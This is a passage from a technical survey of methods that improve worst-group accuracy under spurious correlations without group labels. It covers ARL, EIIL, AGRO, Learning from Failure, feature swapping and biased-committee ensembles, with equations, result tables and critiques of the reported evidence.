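ARL also compared well with a simple method that uses group labels, weighting each example by the inverse frequency of its group and class. That method's worst-group AUC was 0.877 on Adult and 0.784 on LSAC, slightly below ARL's. On COMPAS it was 0.678, above ARL's 0.658. When the adversary was given race, sex and the label instead of the other features, ARL's worst-group AUC on COMPAS rose to 0.681, so group labels helped on that dataset where the other features did not.

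### What the adversary detects

ARL can help a hidden group only if the features and label reveal something about it. To check this, Lahoti and colleagues trained a linear model to predict race and sex from the other features and the class label:

| Dataset | Race predicted correctly | Sex predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 90% | 84% |
| LSAC | 94% | 58% |
| COMPAS | 61% | 78% |

They conclude that the groups are identifiable in Adult and LSAC but less so in COMPAS, which would match the results. The evidence is weak, however, because accuracy depends on the size of the groups. If 94% of the people in a dataset are white, a model that always predicts "white" is 94% accurate without learning anything. The figures for sex also fit the explanation poorly, since the model predicted sex much better in COMPAS than in LSAC.

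The weights on Adult suggest that some of the gains came from the adversary learning to correct class imbalance. Most weights clustered near 1 or near 4. Misclassified examples had high weights, as intended, but so did all the people with high incomes, including those the learner classified correctly. People with high incomes make up only 23% of the data.

Class imbalance in Adult varies by group. About 31% of the non-Black men in the training data have high incomes, compared with 6% of the Black women, so giving high earners more weight particularly affects a group in which they are rare. An adversary that saw only race and sex, and so had to weight both classes within a group equally, raised the smallest group's AUC to only 0.879. Adding the label raised the AUC to 0.907, and replacing race and sex with the other features raised it to 0.942.

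To test the claim about outliers, Lahoti and colleagues flipped the labels of a random fraction of the Adult training examples and measured the AUC for women on a clean test set. DRO's minimum group size was set at 20% of the data. ARL and DRO performed almost equally well when less than 20% of the labels were wrong. Above that level, DRO became much worse, while ARL declined more slowly.

Random label flips are a favourable test for ARL because they are spread evenly over the data. Errors concentrated in one region, such as when annotators misjudge a particular dialect, form a computationally identifiable group of their own. Even random errors can end up in such a region when the data contain a spurious correlation. For example, landbirds on land that are mislabeled as waterbirds share their background and label with real waterbirds on land, so an adversary that sees only these two properties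 would have to give both sets the same weight.

### Dividing the data into environments

An adversary can also divide the training data into groups and leave the weighting to another method. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, call the groups environments and their method EIIL. It builds on invariant learning, which looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. For a model's output Φ(*x*) and two environments *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub>, the condition is

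$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\,e_1]=\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\,e_2]\quad\text{for every output }h$$

The condition requires the same output to imply the same average label in both environments. For example, a model might classify Waterbirds images by background alone. Of the 1,241 images with a water background, 1,057 (85%) show waterbirds. A random division of the data gives about 85% in both halves, so the background appears to satisfy the condition. If one environment instead contains all the images where bird and background match and the other contains the rest, every image with a water background shows a waterbird in the first environment and none does in the second. No division could violate the condition more, and a model trained to satisfy it on these two environments has to stop using the background.

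EIIL searches for such a division in three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM, and freeze it.
2. Give every training example a probability *q<sub>i</sub>*(*e*) of belonging to each of two environments, starting from random values. Adjust these probabilities to maximize the violation, then use them to draw a final assignment for each example.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the two environments with a method that needs group labels, such as group DRO or invariant risk minimization (IRM).

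The second step measures the violation with a quantity from IRM. It multiplies the reference model's outputs by a number *w*, which equals 1, and computes how fast the loss in each environment would change if *w* changed:

$$\max_q\sum_{e\in\{1,2\}}\left\lVert\nabla_w\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\,\tilde\Phi(x_i),\,y_i\big)\right\rVert_{w=1}$$

Here Φ̃ is the frozen reference model. A smaller *w* would reduce the loss in an environment where the model's outputs are too confident, and a larger *w* would reduce it where they are too cautious. IRM trains a model to make the gradient with respect to *w* small in the environments it is given, while EIIL keeps the model fixed and looks for environments that make this gradient large.

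With two classes, the division that maximises the objective always puts the reference model's mistakes in one environment and its correct predictions in the other. Increasing *w* makes every prediction more confident, which raises the loss on misclassified examples and lowers it on correctly classified ones. The two kinds of example therefore have gradients of opposite sign, which cancel if they share an environment. Suppose ten predictions each have log-odds of 2 in favour of the predicted class, and nine are right. Each correct prediction contributes −0.24 to the gradient, and the wrong one contributes 1.76. The objective is about 0.04 if all ten are in one environment and 0.39 if the wrong one is in an environment of its own.

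Creager and colleagues found the same pattern with a faster approximation, which sorts examples by the reference model's confidence and then by label. On two of their datasets, this amounted to separating the model's errors from its correct predictions, which is also how *Just Train Twice* begins. Unlike ARL's adversary, EIIL's search doesn't have to treat similar examples alike, because it gives each example its own probability of belonging to an environment. A mislabeled image whose label the reference model fails to predict goes into the same environment as a real minority image.

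### How well the inferred environments work

The first test used Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in two colours. The task is to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a model that classifies perfectly by shape is right only 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label in 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images. ERM relied on colour and got 13.8% test accuracy. IRM reached 65.5% with the two environments that come with the dataset and 68.4% with the ones EIIL inferred. The standard deviations were above two points, so this is better evidence that inferred environments can match the given ones than that they can beat them. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) reports a smaller difference on the same task, 67.5% against 68.0%.

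EIIL worked despite these wrong labels because the dataset's creators based the colours on the final label, including its errors. The labels are therefore equally noisy whether colour and label agree or disagree. Shape predicts the label correctly about 75% of the time in both environments, so it remains the stable feature.

Creager and colleagues also ran ARL on this dataset, where it reached a test accuracy of 20.7%, only slightly higher than ERM's. In a second comparison, they resampled Adult so that sex predicted income correctly for 94% of the training examples and incorrectly for 94% of the test examples. ERM reached a test accuracy of 31.1%, ARL 61.3% and EIIL 78.8%.

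The linear adversary may partly explain why ARL does worse there. The minority is low-income men and high-income women, and, as in Waterbirds, a linear score based on sex and label can't rank both groups above the majority. The researchers tried 20 settings per method and chose among them by accuracy on the test distribution, so the results are optimistic for all three methods.

On Waterbirds, EIIL put most of the minority images from both classes in the same inferred environment. Group DRO on the two environments reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.7%, compared with 60.3% for ERM and 84.6% for group DRO with the true groups. EIIL closed about three quarters of the gap between the latter two, and average accuracy fell by only 0.4 points.

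The gain on CivilComments came instead from balancing the classes, without any information about identities. EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% for group DRO with identity labels. Creager and colleagues had chosen the reference model by worst-group accuracy on validation data, and this selected a model that gave the same answer for every comment. That model was wrong on every comment of the other class, so the two environments were the toxic and the non-toxic comments.

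This outcome is consistent with how the invariance condition is defined. If one environment contains all the positive examples and the other all the negative ones, every output implies a different label in each, which violates the condition as strongly as possible. So a large violation alone doesn't show that a division has captured a spurious correlation.

### Choosing a biased reference model

EIIL works when the reference model relies on the spurious feature but can do harm otherwise. Creager and colleagues showed this by varying the share of wrong labels in Colored MNIST. Above 20%, colour predicted the training labels better than shape, ERM learned colour, and EIIL matched or exceeded IRM with the given environments. Between 10% and 20%, EIIL was worse than IRM but still better than ERM. Below 10%, ERM learned shape and performed well, while EIIL failed.

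With 5% wrong labels, for example, a reference model that relies on shape makes mistakes mainly on the mislabeled digits. EIIL puts these digits in one environment, where shape almost always predicts the wrong label. Colour agrees with the label about 85% of the time in both environments, so it looks like the stable feature, and the final model learns to ignore shape. When the researchers replaced the ERM reference with a rule that uses only colour, EIIL worked at every noise level. But writing such a rule requires knowing which feature is spurious.

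On Waterbirds, the best reference was a model trained on each image only once, and longer training gave worse results. Creager and colleagues suspect that the network relies on the background early on and that its errors later become less informative, which fits the memorization described in the first section. They suggest choosing the reference by its performance on validation data that resemble the expected shift, but that again requires some knowledge of the shift.

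### AGRO and groups that a network predicts

*AGRO* (Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues, 2022) combines the two uses of an adversary. A small network, the grouper, gives each example a probability of belonging to each of several groups. Like ARL's adversary, it computes its output from a description of the example, so similar examples tend to get similar assignments. The description includes the label, a pretrained model's representation of the input, and the predictions of ERM models that were not trained on the example. If they had been trained on it, memorization could hide the mistakes they would otherwise make.

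The grouper learns to assign examples to groups so that the worst groups' loss rises, and the main model then minimizes that loss. A randomly initialized grouper would put every example into the same group, which reduces the method to ERM. Paranjape and colleagues therefore initialize it with clusters of examples that have similar representations, labels and predictions. They alternate between training the two models only once because further rounds brought no gain. On MultiNLI, group DRO on the clusters alone reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.8%, and training the grouper adversarially raised it to 79.2%.

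The main comparison used strong pretrained models, so the accuracies are not comparable with those in earlier tables. Each method chose its final model by the groups it had inferred itself:

| Group | ERM | EIIL | AGRO | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, negation group | 75.8% | 76.1% | 82.3% | 84.2% |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 90.2% | 78.8% | 96.2% | 97.7% |
| CelebA, blond men | 39.6% | 55.5% | 69.2% | 86.8% |
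| CivilComments, toxic comments that mention Black people | 58.3% | 88.7% | 72.0% | 71.7% |

AGRO improved on ERM in every row. The EIIL column tests environment inference only on Waterbirds, because Paranjape and colleagues used the class labels as environments on the three larger datasets. Using class labels still gave the best result on CivilComments, where toxic comments are rare.

On Waterbirds, EIIL did worse than ERM when its own groups were used to select the model. When Paranjape and colleagues instead selected the model by accuracy on the known worst group, EIIL's accuracy on that group rose from 78.8% to 97.0%, slightly above AGRO's 96.2% under the same rule. They present AGRO as needing no group labels at any stage, but in their appendix they describe using accuracy on the known worst group to tune the fraction of groups that count as worst, so the results in the table may depend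 partly on group labels.

AGRO's groups, unlike ARL's weights for single examples, let people look for a common pattern. Paranjape and colleagues showed annotators examples from a group and asked which of two further examples belonged to it. The annotators were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The groups in MultiNLI suggested correlations that the benchmark doesn't measure, such as one between antonyms and the label "contradiction".

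This works only if the number of groups stays small. Worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell when there were too many, which Paranjape and colleagues attribute to groups of noisy examples. When they divided CelebA into 500 groups, one group with a high error rate contained pictures of a red-haired celebrity labeled as blond.

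## Training a biased and a debiased model in parallel

EIIL works only if its reference model relies on the spurious feature, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. *Learning from Failure* (LfF; Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) trains one model to be as biased as possible. It trains a debiased model alongside it on the same data, with more weight on the examples that the biased model gets wrong. LfF needs no group labels in training, but it assumes that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the real one.

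### Harmful and harmless correlations

The assumption comes from an experiment in which Nam and colleagues swapped the task and the spurious attribute. They used a ten-class version of Colored MNIST in which each digit has its own colour, and 99% of the training images show the digit in that colour. They also used Corrupted CIFAR-10, which pairs ten kinds of object with ten kinds of image corruption, such as snow, fog or pixelation. In the test sets, every combination of class and attribute is equally common, so a model that follows only the spurious attribute is right 10% of the time.

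| Task | Spurious attribute | Accuracy after training with the correlation | Accuracy after training without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 50.34% | 96.41% |
| Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100.0% |
| Object | Corruption | 22.72% | 80.00% |
| Corruption | Object | 98.34% | 99.62% |

The same correlation between colour and digit harms a model trained to classify digits but not one trained to classify colours. Nam and colleagues call a correlation malignant if it lowers accuracy on a test set without that correlation, and benign if it doesn't. They conclude that a correlation is malignant only when the spurious attribute is easier to learn than the target.

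They infer what is "easier" from the same accuracies they want to explain, so the table alone can't confirm the explanation. When they varied the strength of the corruptions, ERM's accuracy on objects fell from 35.37% with the mildest to 22.72% with the most severe. This fits the idea that strong corruptions are easier to learn, but severe corruption also makes the object harder to see. On Colored MNIST, changing how much each colour varied made almost no difference.

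Harmful and harmless correlations also produce different losses during training. When the correlation is harmful, the loss on majority examples quickly drops to almost zero, while the loss on minority examples rises at first and starts to fall only after the network has fitted the majority. When the correlation is harmless, the two loss curves are nearly the same. Nam and colleagues compare the harmful case to an earlier finding that networks learn common patterns before they memorize random labels.

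### Amplifying the bias

With ordinary training, the gap between the two losses closes as the network memorizes the minority examples. To keep it open, LfF trains the biased model with generalized cross entropy (GCE), a loss that other researchers had designed for data with wrong labels:

$$\text{GCE}(p)=\frac{1-p^q}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1$$

Here *p* is again the probability that the model gives to the correct class. As *q* approaches zero, GCE becomes the usual cross-entropy loss −log *p*, and at *q* = 1 it is simply 1 − *p*. Its gradient shows what happens in between:

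$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{GCE}=-p^{\,q-1}\,\nabla_\theta\, p=p^{\,q}\left(-\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{p}\right)=p^{\,q}\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{CE}$$

Each example keeps a fraction *p<sup>q</sup>* of its cross-entropy (CE) gradient. With *q* = 0.7, an example with *p* = 0.9 keeps 93% and one with *p* = 0.1 keeps 20%. Focal loss instead reduces the influence of examples the model already classifies confidently.

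Under GCE, the example with *p* = 0.1 can still have a larger gradient than the one with *p* = 0.9, because its cross-entropy gradient is larger. The cross-entropy gradient with respect to the network's score for the correct class has size 1 − *p*, which is 0.9 for the hard example and 0.1 for the easy one. GCE reduces these to 0.18 and 0.09. In a set of 99 majority examples with *p* = 0.9 and one minority example with *p* = 0.1, GCE reduces the minority example's share of the total gradient size from 8% to 2%.

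The effect reinforces itself because, as the model comes to rely on colour, its *p* on minority examples falls further and they have less power to correct it. At *p* = 0.01, the minority example has less influence than a single majority example. However, the formula has no term for spurious features. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that GCE amplifies whatever the model predicts in the first iterations.

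### The relative-difficulty weight

LfF compares the cross-entropy losses of the two models on each example. If *L<sub>B</sub>* is the loss of the biased model and *L<sub>D</sub>* that of the debiased model, the weight of example *x* is

$$W(x)=\frac{L_B(x)}{L_B(x)+L_D(x)}$$

A minority example and a majority example might have these losses partway through training:

| Example | Biased model's loss | Debiased model's loss | Weight |
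|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 2.3 | 0.7 | 2.3/3.0 = 0.77 |
| Majority | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05/0.55 = 0.09 |

The two networks have the same architecture, and every training step updates both:

1. Draw a batch of examples.
2. Update the biased model to reduce its GCE loss.
3. Compute the weight *W* of each example from the two cross-entropy losses.
4. Update the debiased model to reduce its cross-entropy loss, with each example multiplied by its weight.

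For the third step, Nam and colleagues use a moving average of each example's losses, so a single unusual value has less effect. They took *q* = 0.7 from the work that introduced GCE and deliberately chose a weight formula with no hyperparameters to tune. Only the debiased model is needed after training.

The minority example in the table has more than eight times the weight of the majority example, but this doesn't balance the groups. With 99 such majority examples for each minority example, the minority's share of the total weight rises from 1% to only about 8%.

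Multiplying the weight by the debiased model's loss gives the example's contribution to the objective:

$$W\,L_D=\frac{L_B\,L_D}{L_B+L_D}$$

In LfF, an example's weighted loss is always smaller than either model's loss on it. If the biased model's loss on a majority example is 0.05, the example contributes less than 0.05 however badly the debiased model classifies it. LfF therefore does little to correct the debiased model's mistakes on majority examples.

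The weighted loss pushes the debiased model to fit label errors much more than minority examples. Suppose both models have a loss of 4 on a mislabeled image. Its weight is 0.5, lower than the minority example's 0.77, but it contributes 2.0 to the weighted loss, compared with 0.54 for the minority example. Including the debiased model's loss in the denominator lowers the weight of examples that neither model can fit, but not enough to stop them from dominating the weighted loss.

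### Results on synthetic and real images

Nam and colleagues trained on four versions of each synthetic dataset, with the share of majority examples ranging from 95% to 99.5%. The table gives accuracy on test sets without the correlation:

| Dataset | Majority share | ERM | LfF | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 95% | 77.63% | 85.39% | 84.50% |
| | 98% | 62.29% | 80.48% | 76.30% |
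| | 99% | 50.34% | 74.01% | 71.33% |
| | 99.5% | 35.34% | 63.39% | 59.67% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 95% | 45.24% | 59.95% | 53.15% |
| | 98% | 30.21% | 49.43% | 40.19% |
| | 99% | 22.72% | 41.37% | 32.11% |
| | 99.5% | 17.93% | 31.66% | 29.26% |

LfF beats ERM in every row, even when Colored MNIST has only 300 minority images among 60,000. It also beats group DRO, which had the group labels, but the comparison puts group DRO at a disadvantage. Ten digits and ten colours make 100 groups, and when 99.5% of the images are in the majority groups, the 90 minority groups have about three images each. Group DRO also optimizes for the worst group, while the table shows average accuracy over all groups.

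LfF's gains depend on training the biased model with GCE. When Nam and colleagues used ordinary cross entropy instead, LfF's accuracy at a 99% majority share was 49.90% on Colored MNIST, slightly below ERM, and 25.15% on Corrupted CIFAR-10. A model trained with cross entropy also learns part of the real task, so it gets some minority examples right. The method of combining the models matters too. Replacing LfF's weights with an earlier rule, which uses the biased model's output to mask the other model's predictions, gave 52.41% on Colored MNIST.

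The improvement comes with a large loss of accuracy on majority examples. Nam and colleagues report accuracy separately for minority examples, which make up 90% of the test set, so majority accuracy can be calculated. When 99% of the training examples are majority examples, the debiased model correctly classifies about 72% of majority test images in Colored MNIST and about 58% in Corrupted CIFAR-10, compared with about 99% or more for ERM in both. If new data resembled the training data, LfF would be far less accurate than ERM.

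In CelebA, the correlation is much weaker, and only 55% of the training images fit the rule that women are blond and men are not. LfF raised the average of the four group accuracies from 70.25% to 84.24%, close to group DRO's 85.43%. On the two groups that contradict the rule, accuracy rose from 52.52% to 81.24%. When the task was to detect heavy makeup, accuracy on the contradicting groups rose only from 33.75% to 45.48%, and group DRO reached 50.24%. Liu and colleagues later measured LfF's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, which is a stricter test.

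Nam and colleagues also built a dataset, Biased Action Recognition (BAR), with six actions that usually happen in particular places, such as climbing on a rock wall or diving underwater. With help from crowdworkers, they sorted the photographs into a training set of 1,941 images with the typical place and a test set of 654 others. The training set was thus designed to contain only majority examples, but LfF still raised average accuracy from 51.85% to 62.98%. The training set has hardly any climbers away from rock walls, so finding such images can't explain the gain. Nam and colleagues attribute it to LfF's emphasis on relatively hard images, perhaps ones in which the place is less obvious.

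ReBias, another method that trains two models in parallel, reached 59.74% on BAR. Mucsányi and colleagues explain that its biased model sees only small patches of an image, so it must rely on local cues such as texture. ReBias penalizes statistical dependence between the outputs of the two models. The spurious feature doesn't have to be the one a network learns first, but the developer must know which architecture will capture it.

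### When the loss signal fails

LfF cannot check whether the first feature learned is the spurious one. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that it fails on Colored MNIST if colour is the task. The biased model then learns the real task quickly, and the examples on which it still has a high loss are not the minority examples. As a result, LfF trains the debiased model with less weight on the images that show the right feature most clearly.

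LfF can also do worse than ERM when the correlation is weak. In *Hybrid Sample Synthesis-based Debiasing of Classifier in Limited Data Setting*, Arora and Mazumder (2023) trained models on a version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 in which only half the images had the corruption matched to their class. LfF reached 71.79% accuracy, compared with 74.64% for ERM. With 60% of images matched, LfF was 1.7 points behind. A developer who doesn't know whether the data contain a harmful correlation may therefore lose accuracy by using LfF as a precaution.

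Li, Liu and Ren (2025) argue in *Let Samples Speak* that spurious correlations in real data are too intricate for assumptions such as "the bias is the simpler feature". They look instead at how examples spread out in a network's internal representation.

The signal can also fade during training, even if the assumption is right at the start. When both losses approach zero, the weight becomes a ratio of two tiny numbers. A majority example with losses of 0.004 and 0.001 gets a weight of 0.8, more than the minority example in the table above. The weights then no longer indicate which examples belong to the minority, although they have little effect because the losses they multiply are so small.

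The biased model does more damage if it begins to fit minority examples while the debiased model is still learning. Suppose its loss on the minority example in the table falls from 2.3 to 0.3 while the debiased model's loss stays at 0.7. The example's weight then drops from 0.77 to 0.30, although the debiased model has made no progress on it.

*Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) found that this happens even with GCE. It compared the usual biased model with one trained on labels of the spurious attribute itself, whose training doesn't reward learning the real task. The comparison used Colored MNIST and BFFHQ, each with 1% minority examples. BFFHQ is a set of portraits to be classified as young or old, in which most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men. The model trained with GCE did better on test data without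 the correlation, so it was less biased. As a result, the weights of minority and majority examples were closer together, and the debiased model was less accurate.

Lee, Park and colleagues argue that minority examples act as noise for a model that is supposed to learn only the bias. They therefore use the votes of several briefly trained models to identify likely minority examples. They remove these from the biased model's training data, but still train the debiased model on the full dataset.

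### Weighting cannot add variety

Even with perfect weights, the debiased model still trains on the same few minority images. Arora and Mazumder tested LfF on 5,000 images from Corrupted CIFAR-10, a tenth of the dataset, with 5% minority examples. LfF's accuracy was 32.15%, only slightly higher than ERM's 30.84%. On the full dataset with the same 5% share, LfF reached 58.77% and ERM 41.27%. LfF was slightly worse than ERM on a small version of BFFHQ, but still clearly better on a small version of Colored MNIST.

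The number of distinct minority images may explain much of this. A 10% subset of Corrupted CIFAR-10 with a 5% minority has 250 minority images, as does the full dataset with a 0.5% minority. In separate experiments with the same type of network, LfF had similar accuracy on the two (32.15% and 35.07%), although the full dataset has ten times as many images.

*Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) found that occasionally showing a model a wider selection of minority images was more useful than repeating a few many times. The experiment used the known spurious attributes to control how many minority images were available and how many went into each batch. On Colored MNIST, accuracy was 67.19% when half of every batch consisted of minority images drawn from the version with a 1% minority. It was 77.97% when each batch of 256 contained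 only two minority images, drawn from the version with a 5% minority. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the corresponding accuracies were 33.08% and 36.66%.

### Swapping features between images

Majority images vary widely. Colored MNIST has thousands of differently written sevens, but nearly all are the same colour. Lee, Kim and colleagues combine the shape features of one image with the colour features of another inside the network, rather than combining the pixels.

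One method trains two encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. One encoder is meant to capture the features that define the class, and the other is meant to capture the spurious features. Two simple classifiers each receive both lists joined. The classifier for the spurious features trains with generalized cross entropy (GCE), and the other trains with cross entropy weighted by the relative-difficulty score from Learning from Failure (LfF). To keep the roles separate, each classifier's loss updates only its own encoder.

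After 10,000 training steps, the method begins to shuffle the spurious features among the images in each batch. In Waterbirds, for example, this could pair the bird features from an image of a waterbird on water with the background features from an image of a landbird on land, making an artificial waterbird on land. The main classifier has to predict the label of the image that supplied the bird, while the biased classifier has to predict the label of the image that supplied the background. With ten equally common classes, about nine out of ten shuffled pairs combine different classes, so the correlation between class and spurious features largely disappears.

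These results come from Lee, Kim and colleagues' own versions of the datasets. For BFFHQ, the test set contains only minority examples:

| Dataset | Majority share | ERM | LfF | Feature swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 99.5% | 35.19% | 52.50% | 65.22% |
| | 99% | 52.09% | 61.89% | 81.73% |
| | 95% | 82.17% | 80.57% | 89.66% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 23.08% | 28.57% | 29.95% |
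| | 99% | 25.82% | 33.07% | 36.49% |
| | 95% | 39.42% | 50.27% | 51.13% |
| BFFHQ | 99.5% | 56.87% | 62.2% | 63.87% |

Feature swapping beat LfF by a wide margin on Colored MNIST, but by less than four points on the other two datasets. LfF did worse here than in the original experiments. On Colored MNIST, it gained 17 points over ERM at the 99.5% setting instead of 28, and was slightly less accurate than ERM at 95%. ReBias was the most accurate method on Colored MNIST, with 70.47% accuracy at the 99.5% setting, because its biased model suits a colour cue. It reached only 59.46% on BFFHQ, where the cue is gender rather than local texture.

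The delay before swapping matters most on Colored MNIST. With a 99% majority share, the two encoders reached 74.03% accuracy without swapping. Swapping from the first step lowered accuracy to 72.29%, while delaying it raised accuracy to 81.73%. Lee, Kim and colleagues explain that features the encoders haven't yet separated act as noise when swapped. On BFFHQ, however, even immediate swapping raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.27%.

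There is less evidence that the method works as intended on real photographs. In a check of the trained encoders, the biased classifier's predictions matched colour 98% of the time on Colored MNIST, but matched gender only 49% of the time on BFFHQ, about as often as guessing would. If the biased encoder hasn't captured gender, swapping its features can't produce convincing old women and young men, and the small gain on BFFHQ may have another cause.

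Arora and Mazumder create new minority examples more simply, by blending pixels. They treat the images with the highest LfF weights in each batch as likely minority examples and mix each one with a likely majority image of the same class. On a twentieth of Colored MNIST with a 5% minority, this reached 74.61%, compared with 68.83% for LfF and 67.42% for feature swapping. On the small version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, it scored nine points higher than LfF, but part of that gain could come from extra training, because they had first trained their own model to recognize how far an image had been rotated.

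### Parallel and sequential methods since 2025

*EMO-Debias* compares ways of reducing gender bias in speech emotion recognition, where one recording can express several emotions at once.

The version of LfF in *EMO-Debias* (2025) keeps the two simultaneously trained models, the GCE loss and the moving average. Another method in the same comparison also trains its biased model with GCE, but gives more weight to the emotions on which that model has low confidence. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) describes a two-branch method that first breaks each image into concepts and infers the spurious labels from them. A projection between the branches then suppresses spurious information, and the last stage applies group DRO to the inferred groups.

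Other recent methods train the biased model first. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), the biased model trains for a set number of epochs and then stays frozen while a second model learns the remaining features. Freezing keeps the biased model from fitting more minority examples, but the user has to choose the right time to stop training it. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) uses a model trained on CelebA for one epoch and treats its predictions as labels of the spurious attribute. It then uses these labels to extract a less biased part of an ordinary network, and its results are competitive with LfF's.

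In *Diffusing DeBias*, Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025) train the biased model only on generated images, so it cannot memorize the real minority examples. To make these images, they train a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, on the original data. If at least 95% of a class shares the spurious feature, they expect most of the generated images of that class to have it too.

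Ciranni and colleagues use this model in two ways. In one version, the biased model's losses on the real images guide the debiased model throughout training. In the other, a real image counts as a minority example if the biased model misclassifies it with a loss far above average, and group DRO then uses the resulting groups for training. They report that both versions outperform earlier methods on four benchmarks. However, the biased model cannot memorize label errors either, so mislabeled images could also count as minority examples.

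## Ensembles of biased models

A single biased model is an unreliable detector because its mistakes change from one training run to the next. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee*, trained biased classifiers on CelebA and measured what share of the misclassified images showed blond men. The share varied widely with the learning rate. Even at a fixed learning rate, it differed by up to four percentage points between random initializations, and classifiers with different initializations gave different predictions for some of the blond men.

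One reason is that a spurious attribute such as gender has several visible signs, and a network may learn only some of them. Lee, Park and colleagues trained five biased models on BFFHQ, a set of portraits in which most women are young and most men are old, and mapped the image regions that most influenced each model's output. These regions covered 98% of the lips and 4% of the hair in one model, and 18% of the lips and 74% of the eyebrows in another.

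Suppose that a biased model predicts age from gender and infers gender from long hair. It mistakes a long-haired young man for a young woman and so gets his age right, which hides the fact that he is a minority example. A model that relies on the lips may still misclassify him. A vote among several models can therefore still identify him as a minority example, provided that they don't all get his age right by luck.

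### Filtering by majority vote

The method of Lee, Park and colleagues, BiasEnsemble, uses votes to clean the training data of the biased model in Learning from Failure (LfF):

1. Train five networks from different random initializations for 1,000 steps each, using generalized cross entropy.
2. Count a vote for "majority example" whenever a network gives the labelled class a probability of at least 0.99.
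3. Train LfF's biased model only on the examples with at least three such votes.
4. Train the debiased model on the full dataset with LfF's usual weights.

In the biased model's training, each example thus has a weight of one or zero:

$$v(x)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }\sum_{m=1}^{5}\mathbf{1}[p_m(x)\ge 0.99]\ge 3\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *p<sub>m</sub>*(*x*) is the probability that network *m* gives to the labelled class. The biased model never trains on the removed examples, so its loss on them tends to stay high, and so does their weight in the debiased model's training.

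The filter has to remove minority examples without removing too many majority examples. In an experiment with known group labels on BFFHQ with a 1% minority, LfF's accuracy was 62.10% when its biased model trained on all the data with ordinary cross entropy. Removing 80% of the minority images from that model's data raised accuracy to 79.36%. Also removing 80% of the majority images lowered it to 69.12%, because the biased model needs enough majority examples to learn the shortcut.

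The next comparison isolates the effect of voting. Each dataset has a 1% minority, and Dogs & Cats has colour as its spurious attribute:

| Dataset | LfF | Filter with one model | Filter with five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 76.81% | 79.51% | 81.17% |
| BFFHQ | 69.24% | 71.52% | 75.08% |
| Dogs & Cats | 71.72% | 76.98% | 81.52% |
| BAR | 70.16% | 71.63% | 73.36% |

These are the highest test accuracies reached during training, so all three columns are optimistic. Voting also made the results steadier, reducing the standard deviation on Dogs & Cats from 6.6 points with one model to 1.1 with five. Extra computation doesn't explain the gain in accuracy, since LfF reached only 75.06% on that dataset when trained for the same total number of steps.

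On BFFHQ, filtering with five models removed about as many minority images as filtering with one, about 145 of the 192, but it removed only about 1,480 majority images instead of about 2,940. Even with five models, only 9% of the removed images belonged to the minority. Such low precision would hurt a method that upweighted every removed image, but here it only means that the biased model trains on slightly fewer majority examples.

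The counts also suggest that the models share many of their errors. A single model left 24.5% of the minority images in the data. If five models made independent errors, a majority vote would leave about 10%, but it left 24.4%. On Dogs & Cats, voting reduced the share from 12.0% to 9.5%, but with independent errors it would have fallen to about 1.4%.

A stricter rule removes more minority images but also too many majority images. It appears to have kept an image only if all five models voted for it. The written description reverses the rule, but the counts fit only this version. On BFFHQ, it kept 2.3% of the minority images and 57.5% of the majority images, and accuracy was 70.00%, barely above LfF without a filter.

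Simply averaging the predictions of several biased models doesn't work either. Lee, Park and colleagues trained five biased models alongside the debiased one and computed LfF's example weights from the biased models' average prediction. Accuracy fell from 76.81% to 66.73% on Colored MNIST and hardly changed on BFFHQ. All five models still trained on the minority examples, so they gradually learned the real task.

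### A committee trained on random subsets

Kim and colleagues make their models differ by training each one on a small random subset of the data. On CelebA, they trained a committee of 40 models on 300 images each. Each subset contains two or three blond men on average (300 × 0.85%), so most of the models come to rely on gender. Memorizing labels would hide a model's bias, but a model can't memorize the labels of images outside its subset.

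The method, learning with a biased committee (LWBC), has these steps:

1. Train a backbone, a network that turns images into features, by self-supervised learning, which uses no class labels. Freeze it and put the members and the main classifier on top as small two-layer networks.
2. Train each member on its own subset for a few epochs.
3. For each batch, count how many members classify each example correctly. Turn the count into a weight and update the main classifier on the weighted loss.
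4. Update each member on the true labels within its subset. Outside the subset, train it to imitate the main classifier's output, a technique called knowledge distillation.

Steps 3 and 4 then repeat. As the main classifier learns some of the minority examples, the ensemble members learn to imitate its correct answers, and weight shifts from those examples to harder ones.

If *k* of the *m* members classify an example correctly, its weight is

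$$w(x)=\frac{1}{k/m+\alpha}$$

Kim and colleagues set *α* to 0.02, which limits the weight to 50. A committee of five would give these weights:

| Members that are wrong | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.98 | 1.22 | 1.61 | 2.38 | 4.55 | 50 |

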